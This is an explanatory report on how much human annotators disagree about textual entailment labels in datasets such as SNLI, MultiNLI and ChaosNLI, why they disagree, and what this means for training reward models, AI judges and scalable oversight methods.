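# Human disagreement about entailment and the limits it sets on AI oversight

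## What is entailment, and how do human judgments of it train and check AI systems?

One piece of text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, when a reader of the premise should conclude that the hypothesis is true. For instance, someone who reads that John bought a novel should conclude that John bought a book. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling premise-hypothesis pairs, and AI developers use human judgments of this kind both to train language models and to check what the models write. Many pairs are as easy to judge as the one about the novel, but careful readers disagree about others.

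One photo caption describes a person at sunrise who "is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them". In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) asked 100 people to judge the hypothesis "The person is falling to safety with the parachute" against this caption. The pair is part of their ChaosNLI collection, in which each pair has 100 labels. Fifty people answered that the hypothesis was definitely correct, and fifty that it was neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect. Both answers are easy to defend. A glide under a parachute normally ends in a safe landing, but the caption mentions no danger to escape from, and the person might be towed behind a boat rather than falling.

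### Two definitions

In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, so a single world where the premise is true and the hypothesis is false rules out entailment. The parachute pair fails this standard because in some possible world the wind carries the glider into a power line.

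The logical definition is exact, but it poorly matches how people ordinarily read, as Korman, Mack and colleagues show with examples in *Defining Textual Entailment*. A text that contradicts itself is true in no possible world, so it logically entails everything, including that El Paso is the capital of Texas. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not logically entail that there are Algerians in France, since Paris could have belonged to another country. A reader who learns that most of the passengers survived a crash will conclude that some died, though the text would still be true if everyone had lived.

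People who build software to answer questions or summarise news wanted a definition of entailment closer to what readers do. For a 2005 competition, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006), in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, proposed that a text T entails a hypothesis H when, "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". The definition assumes ordinary knowledge of language and of the world. In one of their examples, the text reports a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. In theory, the cardinal could have been wounded in the shootout and died of it in 1994, but the pair still counts as entailment because the context makes that very improbable. Guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, still gave this as the standard definition in *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011).

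Korman and colleagues also think the definition needs repair. A reader who learns that John entered a million-ticket raffle would infer that he most likely lost, yet the text leaves open who won. A text about a man enjoying a bath surely entails that he has no extreme fear of bathing, but few readers would think to infer this. Under their own definition, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader in a given group "would be justified in inferring" it. For chemists, "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails the same sentence with the chemical formula in place of the name, but not for readers who have never studied chemistry.

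The change of verb affects how to interpret disagreement. A survey can measure what readers *would* infer, and a fifty-fifty result probably means that there is no typical inference. It is harder to settle by counting what readers would be *justified* in inferring, since half of them, or most of them, could be wrong. If entailment is relative to a group, a chemist and a layperson can also give opposite labels and both be right.

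### Precise rules or natural judgments

Dagan and colleagues described their task definition as "clearly not mature yet". The programme in *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), from PASCAL, the European research network that ran the competition, includes a panel on refining the definition. The argument that followed has never quite ended, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski explain it clearly in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*.

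Zaenen and colleagues argued in 2005 that the definition had to be more precise. They wanted to limit how much world knowledge annotators may use, and they wanted annotators to separate entailment from implicature, which is what a text suggests without strictly stating it. For example, "most survived" suggests that some died but doesn't state it. Manning replied in 2006 that annotation should be natural for people without training. On this view, the field should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures, without deciding in advance which ones they may draw.

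How to treat the annotators' disagreement depends on whether the parachute pair has a single correct label. If a rulebook fixes that label, either at least fifty of the 100 annotators made an error or the rulebook has a gap, and the remedy is better rules and more training. If the purpose is to describe what people infer, a careful reader who answers "neutral" has made no mistake, and the description should include the split. Researchers call such valid differences human label variation.

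Precise rules for judging entailment can produce odd labels. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. They contradict each other only if they describe the same event. If a rule told annotators always to assume a single event, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court would contradict a sentence about somebody's sandwich at lunch. The opposite rule would leave almost no contradictions except between sweeping universal statements. Bowman and colleagues mostly avoided the choice by having both sentences in a pair describe the same photograph.

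Natural judgments also have a drawback. If the instructions are light, annotators must decide for themselves how probable a conclusion must be to count as entailed, and they may decide differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski report no formal consensus on the trade-off but a clear shift towards Manning's position, visible in the large datasets that prioritize natural inferences over strict guidelines. The shift was only partial, because most of those datasets still assign each pair one correct label, which makes more sense when annotators have strict guidelines to follow.

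### Three labels, five annotators and a vote

The usual labels are entailment, contradiction (the hypothesis is false if the premise is true) and neutral (neither). They are older than the large datasets. *Natural Language Inference* (MacCartney, 2009) describes a test suite from the 1990s with the answers yes, no and unknown, whereas systems in the first three PASCAL competitions only had to decide whether entailment held.

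Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford corpus, SNLI, by showing paid online workers a photo caption without the photo. Each worker wrote one caption that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. "Definitely" is stricter than "most likely", the wording Dagan and colleagues used, and an annotator who takes it literally has good reason to call the parachute pair neutral.

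For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers then chose a label without seeing the author's choice, giving each of these pairs five labels. A label with at least three votes became the "gold" label, meaning the correct answer for training and testing. Pairs with no such majority, such as a two-two-one split, were marked with a dash and left out of the experiments. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes the same procedure for MultiNLI, whose premises come from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls and government reports. In both corpora, the test data was labeled by vote, but most training pairs have only the label chosen by the person who wrote the hypothesis.

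Dagan and colleagues had two people judge each pair and discarded every pair on which the two disagreed, about 20% of the total. One organiser then removed another 13% that looked controversial. Removing these pairs made the test cleaner but left out the hard cases.

Using the majority label is a compromise between keeping all the judgments and deleting the pairs that annotators disagree on. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that it is appropriate only if people all tend to resolve uncertainty in the same way, so that their differences are noise around one answer. The majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. The parachute pair originally had three votes for entailment and two for neutral, and it entered SNLI simply as entailment.

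Five annotators are a small sample of readers. If readers at large divide evenly between two labels, five picked at random will all agree one time in sixteen. If readers divide 70 to 30, the minority label will win the vote about 16% of the time. Instead of recording only the majority label, developers can keep the label distribution, which is the share of annotators who chose each label. If half chose entailment and half chose neutral, the distribution is 0.5 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. Developers call these shares soft labels when they train a model on them instead of on a single answer. An item is contested if a substantial minority of careful annotators rejects the majority label.

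### Measures of spread, distance and agreement

Entropy measures how widely the labels on one item spread. Its formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose label i. For the parachute item, H = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit. A unanimous item has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even three-way split has 1.58. Another ChaosNLI item, on whether a woman wearing headphones is listening to music, drew 93 votes for neutral and 7 for entailment, which gives 0.37 bits. Some researchers use natural logarithms, which multiply these values by 0.69, so entropies from different papers are not always comparable.

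To compare a model with people, one needs a distance between two distributions. Suppose a model is certain that the parachute pair is entailment. Its distribution q is (1, 0, 0), and the human distribution p is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Nie and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which starts from the midpoint of the two, m = (0.75, 0.25, 0). The next step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each distribution from m, where KL(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ). The distance is the square root of the average of the two divergences:

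√(½ × (0.208 + 0.415)) = 0.56

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no label in common. It compares each distribution with their midpoint because the direct divergence KL(p‖q) can be infinite, as it is in this example, where the model gives zero probability to a label that half the annotators chose. Papers that report the Jensen-Shannon *divergence* leave out the square root, which would make the figure here 0.31.

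Total variation distance is simpler. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the human and model probabilities for each label, which here is ½ × (|0.5 − 1| + |0.5 − 0| + |0 − 0|) = 0.5. This means half of the annotators would have to change their label for the human distribution to match the model's.

Kappa and alpha measure agreement across a whole set of items and correct for chance. Two people who label at random will sometimes agree, so raw agreement overstates their consistency. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The two judges in the PASCAL competition agreed on roughly 80% of pairs. With two labels used about equally often, they would agree on about 50% by chance, so kappa is about (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

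That is Cohen's version, for two annotators. Fleiss's version handles more than two by counting the pairs of annotators who agree on each item. Five annotators form ten pairs, and in a three-to-two split only four of the ten agree. A dataset of only such splits, with the three labels equally common overall, would have a kappa of (0.4 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.1, even though every item had a majority label.

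Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two people label five items and differ on one, and their ten labels are half "true" and half "false". Observed disagreement is 0.2. Two labels drawn at random from those ten differ with probability 0.56, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.56 = 0.64. Alpha is useful when annotators skip items, and on a graded scale it can treat a small disagreement as less serious than a large one. A low value of either statistic is ambiguous because careless annotators and contested items both lower it.

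### Where these judgments enter AI systems

The most direct use of entailment is the support check, which tests whether a source is enough to back a claim. Researchers also call this kind of support faithfulness or attribution. The source serves as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. MacCartney listed such uses in 2009, including checking that a summary follows from the documents it summarises. The same check now applies to chatbot answers that cite web pages and to reports that a model writes from a company's files. People label examples as supported or unsupported, and developers use the labels to train and score automatic fact-checkers.

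Developers use reward models to train language models on human judgments. Typically, annotators see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model on many such choices to score answers, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. When two answers differ mainly in whether a claim follows from a document, or a conclusion from the steps before it, the choice depends on a judgment of entailment, though few annotators think of it that way. The training data usually includes only the choice, not whether other annotators would have made it.

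An AI judge is a language model that gives the verdict a human annotator would otherwise give. The developer supplies the source, the claim and instructions, and the model returns a label or a score. Judges are fast and cheap enough to grade millions of answers, and their scores can serve as a reward in training. Developers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so disagreement among the human annotators also affects the test.

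Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI work they could not evaluate unaided. A person may be unable to assess a 200-page technical analysis as a whole, but could check one of its claims against a cited passage. Some methods split the work into small questions like this. In another approach, debate, two models argue for opposite answers until the dispute narrows to a point that a human judge can decide. Either way, a person often has to decide whether a statement follows from a short text. The methods depend on people answering such questions reliably, and some of the questions will be no bigger than the one about the parachute.

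## How much do people disagree about entailment, and do more labels or more context settle it?

Most pairs are easier than the one about the parachute. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each of roughly 57,000 SNLI pairs. All five labels matched for 58% of these pairs, and only 2% had no majority label. Williams and colleagues got nearly the same figures for MultiNLI, even though its premises are more varied. In SNLI, people agreed most about contradiction (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.77) and least about neutral (0.60).

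The other 40% of pairs are hard to interpret from five labels. A lone dissenter may have misread the sentence, or may have read it the way a third of all readers would. If the disagreement is noise, collecting more labels should show that nearly everyone gives the same answer. If people disagree because a short text leaves too much out, more context should lead them to agree. Researchers have tested both predictions, and neither holds up well for the contested pairs.

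### One cluster of ratings or two

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five datasets and showed every pair to 50 online workers. The workers moved a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true" instead of choosing among three labels. The midpoint was for a hypothesis that the premise leaves open. No sentence had more than 20 words, which kept the reading easy.

The researchers then removed 14 workers whose ratings correlated unusually weakly with other people's, and 37 who had given too few usable ratings. After they dropped pairs with fewer than 15 ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. Some people push a slider to its ends while others stay near the middle, so the researchers rescaled each worker's ratings within a batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

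If a pair has one true answer and disagreement is just noise around it, the ratings should form a single bell curve, or Gaussian, which may be wide for a hard pair and narrow for an easy one. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten random ratings for each pair and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single Gaussian, and the other was a mixture, which is a weighted sum of Gaussians with weights that add up to 1. The fitting procedure determined the number of Gaussians in the mixture, which could be one. They then calculated how probable the ten held-out ratings were under each model and averaged the results over ten random splits.

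The unseen ratings matter because a mixture is more flexible than a single Gaussian, so it can match almost any set of ratings it was fitted to. Suppose half the ratings for a pair lie near 0 and half near 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. The best single Gaussian is centred on 0.75, where there are almost no ratings, and has a standard deviation of 0.81. It gives a new rating of 0 a probability density of 0.32, while the mixture gives it 0.66. But if the two groups were an accident of the sample and the next person answered 0.75, the mixture would give that rating a density of only 0.06, while the single Gaussian would give it 0.49.

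The two models predicted the unseen ratings equally well for most pairs, which means that those pairs had one consensus. Where the models differed, the mixture nearly always did better. A third component rarely mattered, but about 20% of the pairs had a second component with a weight above 0.2. In one of these pairs, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and in another, about whether a statement that somebody "confessed" is therefore true.

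This is good evidence that the splits recur among new raters from the same pool. It is weaker evidence that both clusters are reasonable, because a second cluster would also appear if a fifth of the workers misunderstood a pair in the same way. The filtering probably removed some careless workers, but it may also have removed a few who honestly disagreed.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also divided the slider into thirds to recover the three usual labels. The majority of their raters matched the original label for 79% of the SNLI pairs and 71% of the MultiNLI pairs. Some mismatches must come from where they placed the dividing points. The pairs also came from training data, where the original label is usually one person's choice.

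### A hundred labels for the closest votes

Nie and colleagues deliberately selected items that annotators had disagreed on. For the main part of ChaosNLI, they took only the SNLI and MultiNLI development items on which exactly three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label. There were 1,514 such items in SNLI and 1,599 in MultiNLI, out of about 10,000 in each set. They added 1,532 items from a different task, in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for how a story developed, and collected 100 new labels for each item.

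The researchers wanted to measure disagreement, so they could not use agreement among annotators as a quality check. Instead they tested workers on easy items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had agreed. A new worker had to get five of these right to start, and about 40% of applicants for the entailment task failed. Those who passed did 10 to 12 practice items with corrections. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% or who missed four in a row. Even with this screening, accuracy on the easy items levelled off at around 92%. The median worker spent 10 to 13 seconds on an item.

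With 100 labels, some close votes became lopsided. Three of the original five annotators had answered "neutral" when asked whether a man seen cocking two pistols was preparing to fire them, but 94 of the 100 new annotators chose entailment. Other pairs stayed divided, such as one that Choi (2026) cites in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* Its premise is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful", and its hypothesis is that some of them are very unhelpful. Twenty-five people chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. Choi also counted 28 items on which the leading labels were still tied after 100 votes. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the entropy of the items runs from 0 to 1.58 bits, nearly the whole possible range.

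The majority label changed for 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the selected MultiNLI items. Nie and colleagues chose these items because the first vote had been close, so the figures are not error rates for the two datasets. The changes amount to only 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. These percentages are minimums, since a few labels might also have changed among the items that nobody relabelled.

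Small panels explain much of the change. Suppose readers choose between only two labels and, before the vote, every possible split among readers is equally likely. After a three-to-two vote, there is a 34% chance that most readers would choose the losing label. The original annotators could therefore have been perfectly careful and still produced about as many wrong majorities as Nie and colleagues found. Sampling is probably not the full explanation, because the changes favored particular labels. Neutral gained 136 majorities in the SNLI part, while entailment gained 228 in the MultiNLI part. Nie and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI's variety of genres has something to do with this, but they leave the question open.

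A second panel of 100 people divided in much the same way as the first. Nie and colleagues recruited it to label 200 items from each of the SNLI and MultiNLI parts, and no one served on both panels. The average Jensen-Shannon distance between the two panels' label distributions was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MultiNLI. Two random samples of 100 from the same population would differ by roughly 0.04 to 0.08 by chance, so the panels were about as similar as two such samples would be. The second panel's majority label matched the first panel's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MultiNLI items, but it matched the old five-person label on only 78% and 66%.

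More labels show fairly precisely how readers divide, and they correct majorities that rested on a single vote. But they don't remove the disagreement, and on an item near 50–50 they don't produce a dependable majority.

People disagree much less about pairs that were originally unanimous. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the selected SNLI items. If both figures are in bits, they correspond to a 94–6 split and a 76–24 split. Workers who miss 8% of easy checks could produce a 94–6 split through mistakes alone, so most unanimous pairs probably involve little real disagreement, though a few exceptions could be lost in the average.

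### More context

The disagreement may come from missing context. Readers of the parachute caption had to imagine the rest of the scene, and they might have agreed if they had been given more detail.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether more context reduces disagreement, using sentences from Wikipedia. They made each hypothesis by replacing one word of a sentence with a related word, such as its opposite or a more general term. Raters saw the two words alone, the two sentences, or the whole source paragraph followed by the hypothesis. The average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs, so people disagreed more when they had more context.

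In one example, people mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal that focused on what people do on the water, a large group moved towards contradiction and a smaller group stayed at neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people give words without context a conventional default meaning that most of them share. A paragraph gives readers more to reason from, including guesses about what the writer means, and they don't all reason the same way.

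They call the experiment exploratory and point out an obvious confound. A paragraph takes more effort to read than a word, and tired or hurried raters give more erratic answers, which would raise the variance even if everyone understood the text the same way.

Their other measure, how much better a mixture of Gaussians predicts unseen ratings than a single Gaussian, partly addresses this worry. Random inattention should widen a single bell curve without creating a second peak, so it should not increase this gain. The gain rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, which suggests that people interpreted the sentences in more than one way. For paragraphs it was 0.22, statistically no different from sentences. Variance rose most from sentences to paragraphs, but with no clear increase in separate clusters, so fatigue could explain that rise. The experiment gives no sign that context reduces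 disagreement, and only weak evidence that a full paragraph increases it.

A photograph supplies context with much less reading. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) took 225 pairs that SNLI labels neutral and replaced each caption with the photo it describes. They named the resulting dataset VariNLI-VE. The same five people judged both versions of each pair, always starting with the text and never seeing the two versions back to back. For each judgment, they gave a label, a one-sentence explanation and a confidence score from 1 to 6.

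The photos did not clearly reduce disagreement. Average entropy was 0.47 bits with the caption and 0.54 with the photo, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.15. Three of the 21 annotators helped write the study, and without their labels the difference fell to 0.002 bits.

Although the average was stable, many individual items changed. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85. On another 22, the level stayed the same but the mix of labels changed, so the pattern of disagreement changed on 170 of the 225 items. On 27 more, all five people switched together from one label to another. The remaining 28 items kept the same distribution.

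A picture can create disagreement. In one pair, the caption reads "A man, a gun, and a dog", and the hypothesis is that a hunter is posing with his dog. With only the caption, all five annotators chose neutral, since the man might not be a hunter and the dog might not be his. After seeing the photo, which shows him shooting, two chose contradiction because he clearly wasn't posing, one chose entailment because he was clearly hunting, and two stayed with neutral. In another pair, about whether a dog playing with a football is happy, three people chose neutral and two chose entailment, and all of them gave the same answer with the photo. They disagreed about whether anyone can tell that a dog is happy, so more evidence about this dog didn't help.

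The figure of 170 needs some care because one changed vote among five annotators is enough to alter the pattern, and the design doesn't include a second reading of the same caption to show how often people change their minds anyway. The researchers also picked items so that two-thirds of the photos had a label other than neutral in an earlier dataset, which made large shifts likely. Still, the distributions for caption and photo differed by an average total variation distance of 0.48, equivalent to more than two votes in five, which a few stray changes of mind would not produce.

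The confidence scores are perhaps the most useful result for anyone designing an annotation task. On captions, people rated their confidence at an average of 5.4 out of 6 when all five agreed, and 4.7 when they split three to two. The photo scores were almost the same. Confidence fell only a little as disagreement rose, and people on both sides of a split were usually fairly sure of their answer. A developer who asks annotators to flag items they feel unsure about will miss many of the contested ones.

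Matching labels can also hide different reasons. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations, each pair written by one person about the two versions of an item. In 157 pairs, the person kept the label but gave a new reason.

### Models on the same items

Language models also do worse where people disagree. In 2020, Nie and colleagues trained the leading models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa, on more than 900,000 entailment pairs and tested them on the ChaosNLI items, which they sorted into equal groups by entropy. Accuracy against the new majority label was around 90% in the group with the most agreement and around 50% in the group with the least. The scores are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the result changed how researchers read the benchmarks. The best models made most of their remaining errors on items where people also disagreed, so a higher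 score might only mean better guesses about which label had narrowly won the most votes.

The same models were poor at predicting how people's answers would divide. On the MultiNLI items, the best of them had a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.31 from the human distribution. Giving each label a probability of one third would have scored 0.30, and the second human panel scored 0.07. A year earlier, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had similarly found that even on pairs where BERT chose the majority label, its probabilities didn't resemble the spread of human answers.

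In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with larger models that had no special training for the task. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest, matched the majority label on 70% of the MultiNLI items and 67% of the SNLI items. Its accuracy was often close to perfect where people agreed, and fell as they disagreed more. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the model's MultiNLI errors and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one, the premise was that Cuba "wouldn't like" being annexed, and the hypothesis was that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The model answered neutral, as did 31 of the 100 annotators, but the official answer is contradiction. Unlike in 2020, larger models came closer to the human distributions, but they were still much further from them than one human panel is from another.

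Riedler and colleagues found the same pattern in 13 models that accept images. The best two matched the human majority on 91% of the captions, while the best score on photos was 62%. Part of the gap arose because most captions were labelled neutral, while the photo labels were more varied. But on the 81 items labelled neutral in both versions, every model still did worse with the photo, by 12 to 42 percentage points. Contradictions were especially hard, and no model recognised more than 42% of those in the photos. Accuracy was generally lower on items people disagreed about. The models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with human disagreement, with a median correlation of 0.24 for captions and 0.15 for photos. The models were fairly small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, so these scores don't describe the strongest systems of late 2026.

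### How many ordinary items are contested?

None of the three studies used a random sample of ordinary items. ChaosNLI consists mostly of items with close votes, Riedler and colleagues chose pairs labelled neutral, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski balanced theirs across labels and datasets. The best starting point for estimating how much people disagree is therefore the five original labels in SNLI and MultiNLI, and the counts of close votes in ChaosNLI. For comparison, *KLUE* (2021) reports a check in which four annotators judged officially labelled pairs from two Korean datasets.

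| Dataset | Everyone agreed | One person dissented | Two or more dissented |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| MultiNLI | 58% | 24% | 18% |
| VariNLI-VE, captions | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| VariNLI-VE, photos | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| KLUE-NLI (Korean) | 71% | 24% | 5% |
| KorNLI (Korean) | 38% | 18% | 44% |

Careless mistakes could explain most of the cases where only one person dissents. Suppose five people label a pair that has one clear answer, and each has an 8% chance of making a mistake, the rate at which ChaosNLI's annotators missed easy checks. Exactly one of them will make a mistake about 29% of the time, and two or more will about 5% of the time. In SNLI and MultiNLI, two or more people dissented on 17% or 18% of the pairs, over three times the share that mistakes would produce. Subtracting that 5% leaves about 12% as a cautious estimate of the share of pairs whose label is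 contested.

The true share is probably higher. If readers divide 75 to 25 on an item, a panel of five will show at most one dissenter 63% of the time, so some contested items look easy. SNLI's labels came largely from about 30 trusted workers, who may have made mistakes less than 8% of the time. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's figure of 20% also supports a higher share, although their sample was different. Overall, the evidence suggests that between a tenth and a quarter of the items in SNLI and MultiNLI are contested, and a fifth is a reasonable single guess.

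That guess may not hold for other data. The two Korean datasets use the same task and the same three labels, yet at least two of the four annotators rejected the official label on 5% of pairs in one and 44% in the other. SNLI and MultiNLI may also be easier than ordinary text, because workers wrote each hypothesis to fit one of the three labels. News summaries and chatbot answers aren't written that way, and readers may well disagree more often about the claims in them.

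## Why do people disagree, and how much of it is error?

If about a fifth of NLI items are contested, the right response depends on why people disagree about them. An annotation error is a label that someone gave for an invalid reason, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button. Better instructions and screening can reduce errors, but they won't remove human label variation, where people have valid reasons for choosing different labels. A vote of 60 to 40 could come from either, and we can't tell which from the count alone. Researchers have looked for causes in the sentences, asked annotators for their reasons, and later asked the same annotators whether they still accepted those reasons.

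### Ten sources of disagreement

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) examined the sentences in 450 MultiNLI items from ChaosNLI and 60 more on which the original five annotators had reached no majority. They looked for anything that could lead readers to different answers. They found ten sources of disagreement and sorted them into three classes: uncertain sentence meaning, gaps in the annotation guidelines, and annotator behaviour. The counts below are for the 450 ChaosNLI items, and some items have more than one source.

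| Class | Source | What readers can differ about | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | Probabilistic enrichment | Whether a likely conclusion is likely enough | 165 |
| Sentence meaning | Lexical | What a particular word covers | 124 |
| Sentence meaning | Implicature | Whether a mere suggestion counts | 24 |
| Sentence meaning | Imperfection | What a fragment or typing error means | 22 |
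| Sentence meaning | Presupposition | Whether an unstated assumption counts | 12 |
| Guidelines | Coreference | Whether both sentences are about the same person, thing or event | 75 |
| Guidelines | Interrogative hypothesis | How a question can be true or false | 15 |
| Guidelines | Temporal reference | At what time the hypothesis has to hold | 12 |
| Annotator behaviour | Minimally added content | Whether a small extra detail matters | 51 |
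| Annotator behaviour | High overlap | Whether near-identical wording is enough | 8 |

The most common source of disagreement is uncertainty about how likely a conclusion must be to count as entailed. In one premise, someone calls something absurd, and "Sir James nodded again". Sixty-three of the 100 annotators concluded that Sir James thinks it's absurd, while 35 chose neutral. Most of them probably pictured the same scene, but they differed over whether a nod is enough evidence of agreement.

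Coreference is the main gap in the guidelines. In one premise, Nur Jahan, the wife of Jahangir, puts up a building for her father, "who served as Mughal Prime Minister". The hypothesis is that her husband held that post. Readers who assume that both sentences are about the same prime minister will choose contradiction, as 31 did. The two men could also have served at different times, which supports neutral, the choice of 45. The other 24 chose entailment, which is hard to defend, and they probably skimmed the sentence. Disagreement on a single item can therefore include both valid variation and error.

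The third class, annotator behaviour, includes items where people ignore a small addition in the hypothesis. In one item, the premise is that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds lie empty. The hypothesis is the same claim with "said the report" added, although the premise mentions no report. Ninety-seven people chose entailment. Only seven did for another item, where the hypothesis added that rental equipment was available "all year round". Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that readers are more willing to accept an extra detail when it is far from the main point of the sentence.

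On a strict reading, the 97 people who overlooked the report were wrong and the other three were right. But Dagan and colleagues define entailment by what a human reader would typically infer, so under their definition the answer the 97 gave nearly determines which label is correct. A label therefore isn't an error just because few people choose it. Someone checking AI-written summaries for invented sources would want the judgment of the three.

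Jiang and de Marneffe also point out that the same label distribution can arise in two ways. In the Sir James item, each reader may be about 60% confident that Sir James agrees, and a 60–40 split may reflect that shared uncertainty. In the prime minister item, readers can be quite sure of their answer once they have decided whom the sentences are about, so the same split can come from two confident readings. Clearer wording would probably help only in the second case.

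Logical words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only" explain little of the disagreement, although they change which conclusions follow from a sentence and careless readers could easily lose track of them. Choi used a program to tag such words in all 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI items in ChaosNLI. Classifying sentences by these tags explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in entropy between items, and a model with 20 logical features explained 5%. Given one item with above-median entropy and one with below-median entropy, a similar model could pick the more contested one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The tagger missed some constructions, such as conditionals, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

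One weakness of the taxonomy is that it is easy to find a possible cause of disagreement after the fact. Jiang and de Marneffe found one in all but 11 of the first 400 items they examined. Yet in about one in six of the cases in the table, at least 80 of the 100 annotators gave the same label. The two linguists mostly agreed about the causes, with an alpha of 0.69, but neither had direct evidence of what the annotators were thinking.

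### Reasons in the annotators' own words

To study why annotators disagree, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe built the LiveNLI dataset, described in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023). They recruited 48 native English speakers to label 122 MultiNLI items and explain every label they chose. People could give an item more than one label, and each item received at least ten explanations. In earlier datasets, people had often explained a label that somebody else had declared correct, so their explanations didn't show why annotators disagreed.

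Many of the explanations fitted the taxonomy, but not always as the linguists had expected. When one of the researchers sorted the items again using the new explanations, the result agreed poorly with the original sorting (alpha = 0.30). Experts can usually name a plausible cause of disagreement on a contested item, but it often isn't the annotators' reason.

The explanations also revealed a source of disagreement that the taxonomy had missed. People can take the same sentence to answer different questions, and linguists call the question a reader has in mind the "question under discussion". In one item, the premise says that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the hypothesis says that he has a very large pundit following because of his stance on air strikes. Some people asked themselves whether he has a large following, and others whether air strikes are the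 reason for it. Differences of this kind played a part in 28 of the 122 items.

This category replaced both sources of disagreement that Jiang and de Marneffe had classed as annotator behaviour. Someone who ignores "said the report" may have decided that the sentence is about hospital beds and judged the part that matters, rather than been careless. The labels are the same, but the change treats these disagreements as close to valid interpretation instead of close to error.

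People also gave the same label for different reasons. Two annotators chose neutral for the Stephanopoulos item. One objected that "most pundits" might mean two out of three, which isn't a large following, while the other thought Stephanopoulos might have a following for some other reason. In another item, a speaker is sick of winter, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer". One person chose contradiction because the text is about winter, not summer, and another because somebody who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. Jiang and colleagues found 16 clear cases like these, in about 13% of the items.

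A broader comparison suggests that such differences are more common. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as relying on word meaning, background knowledge, or the fact that something isn't mentioned in the text. When four LiveNLI annotators who had labelled many of the same items all gave the same label, only 62% of the pairs of explanations used the same kind of reasoning. The figure was 76% for four annotators in VariErr, a dataset made to separate error from variation.

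Hong and colleagues also found that annotators differed in their habits. In LiveNLI, one person drew inferences from background knowledge in 54% of their explanations, and another did so in 16%. In VariErr, one person chose neutral nearly 60% of the time, while another, labelling the same items, chose it 44% of the time. An item's label distribution therefore depends partly on which annotators label it.

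One example is an item that appears in both LiveNLI and VariErr. In the premise, an author begins with hunches about what can go wrong in running an agency, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Three of the four LiveNLI annotators chose contradiction, while three of the four in VariErr chose neutral. Two of the LiveNLI annotators gave almost the same reason, that the text doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic, but one chose neutral and the other chose contradiction.

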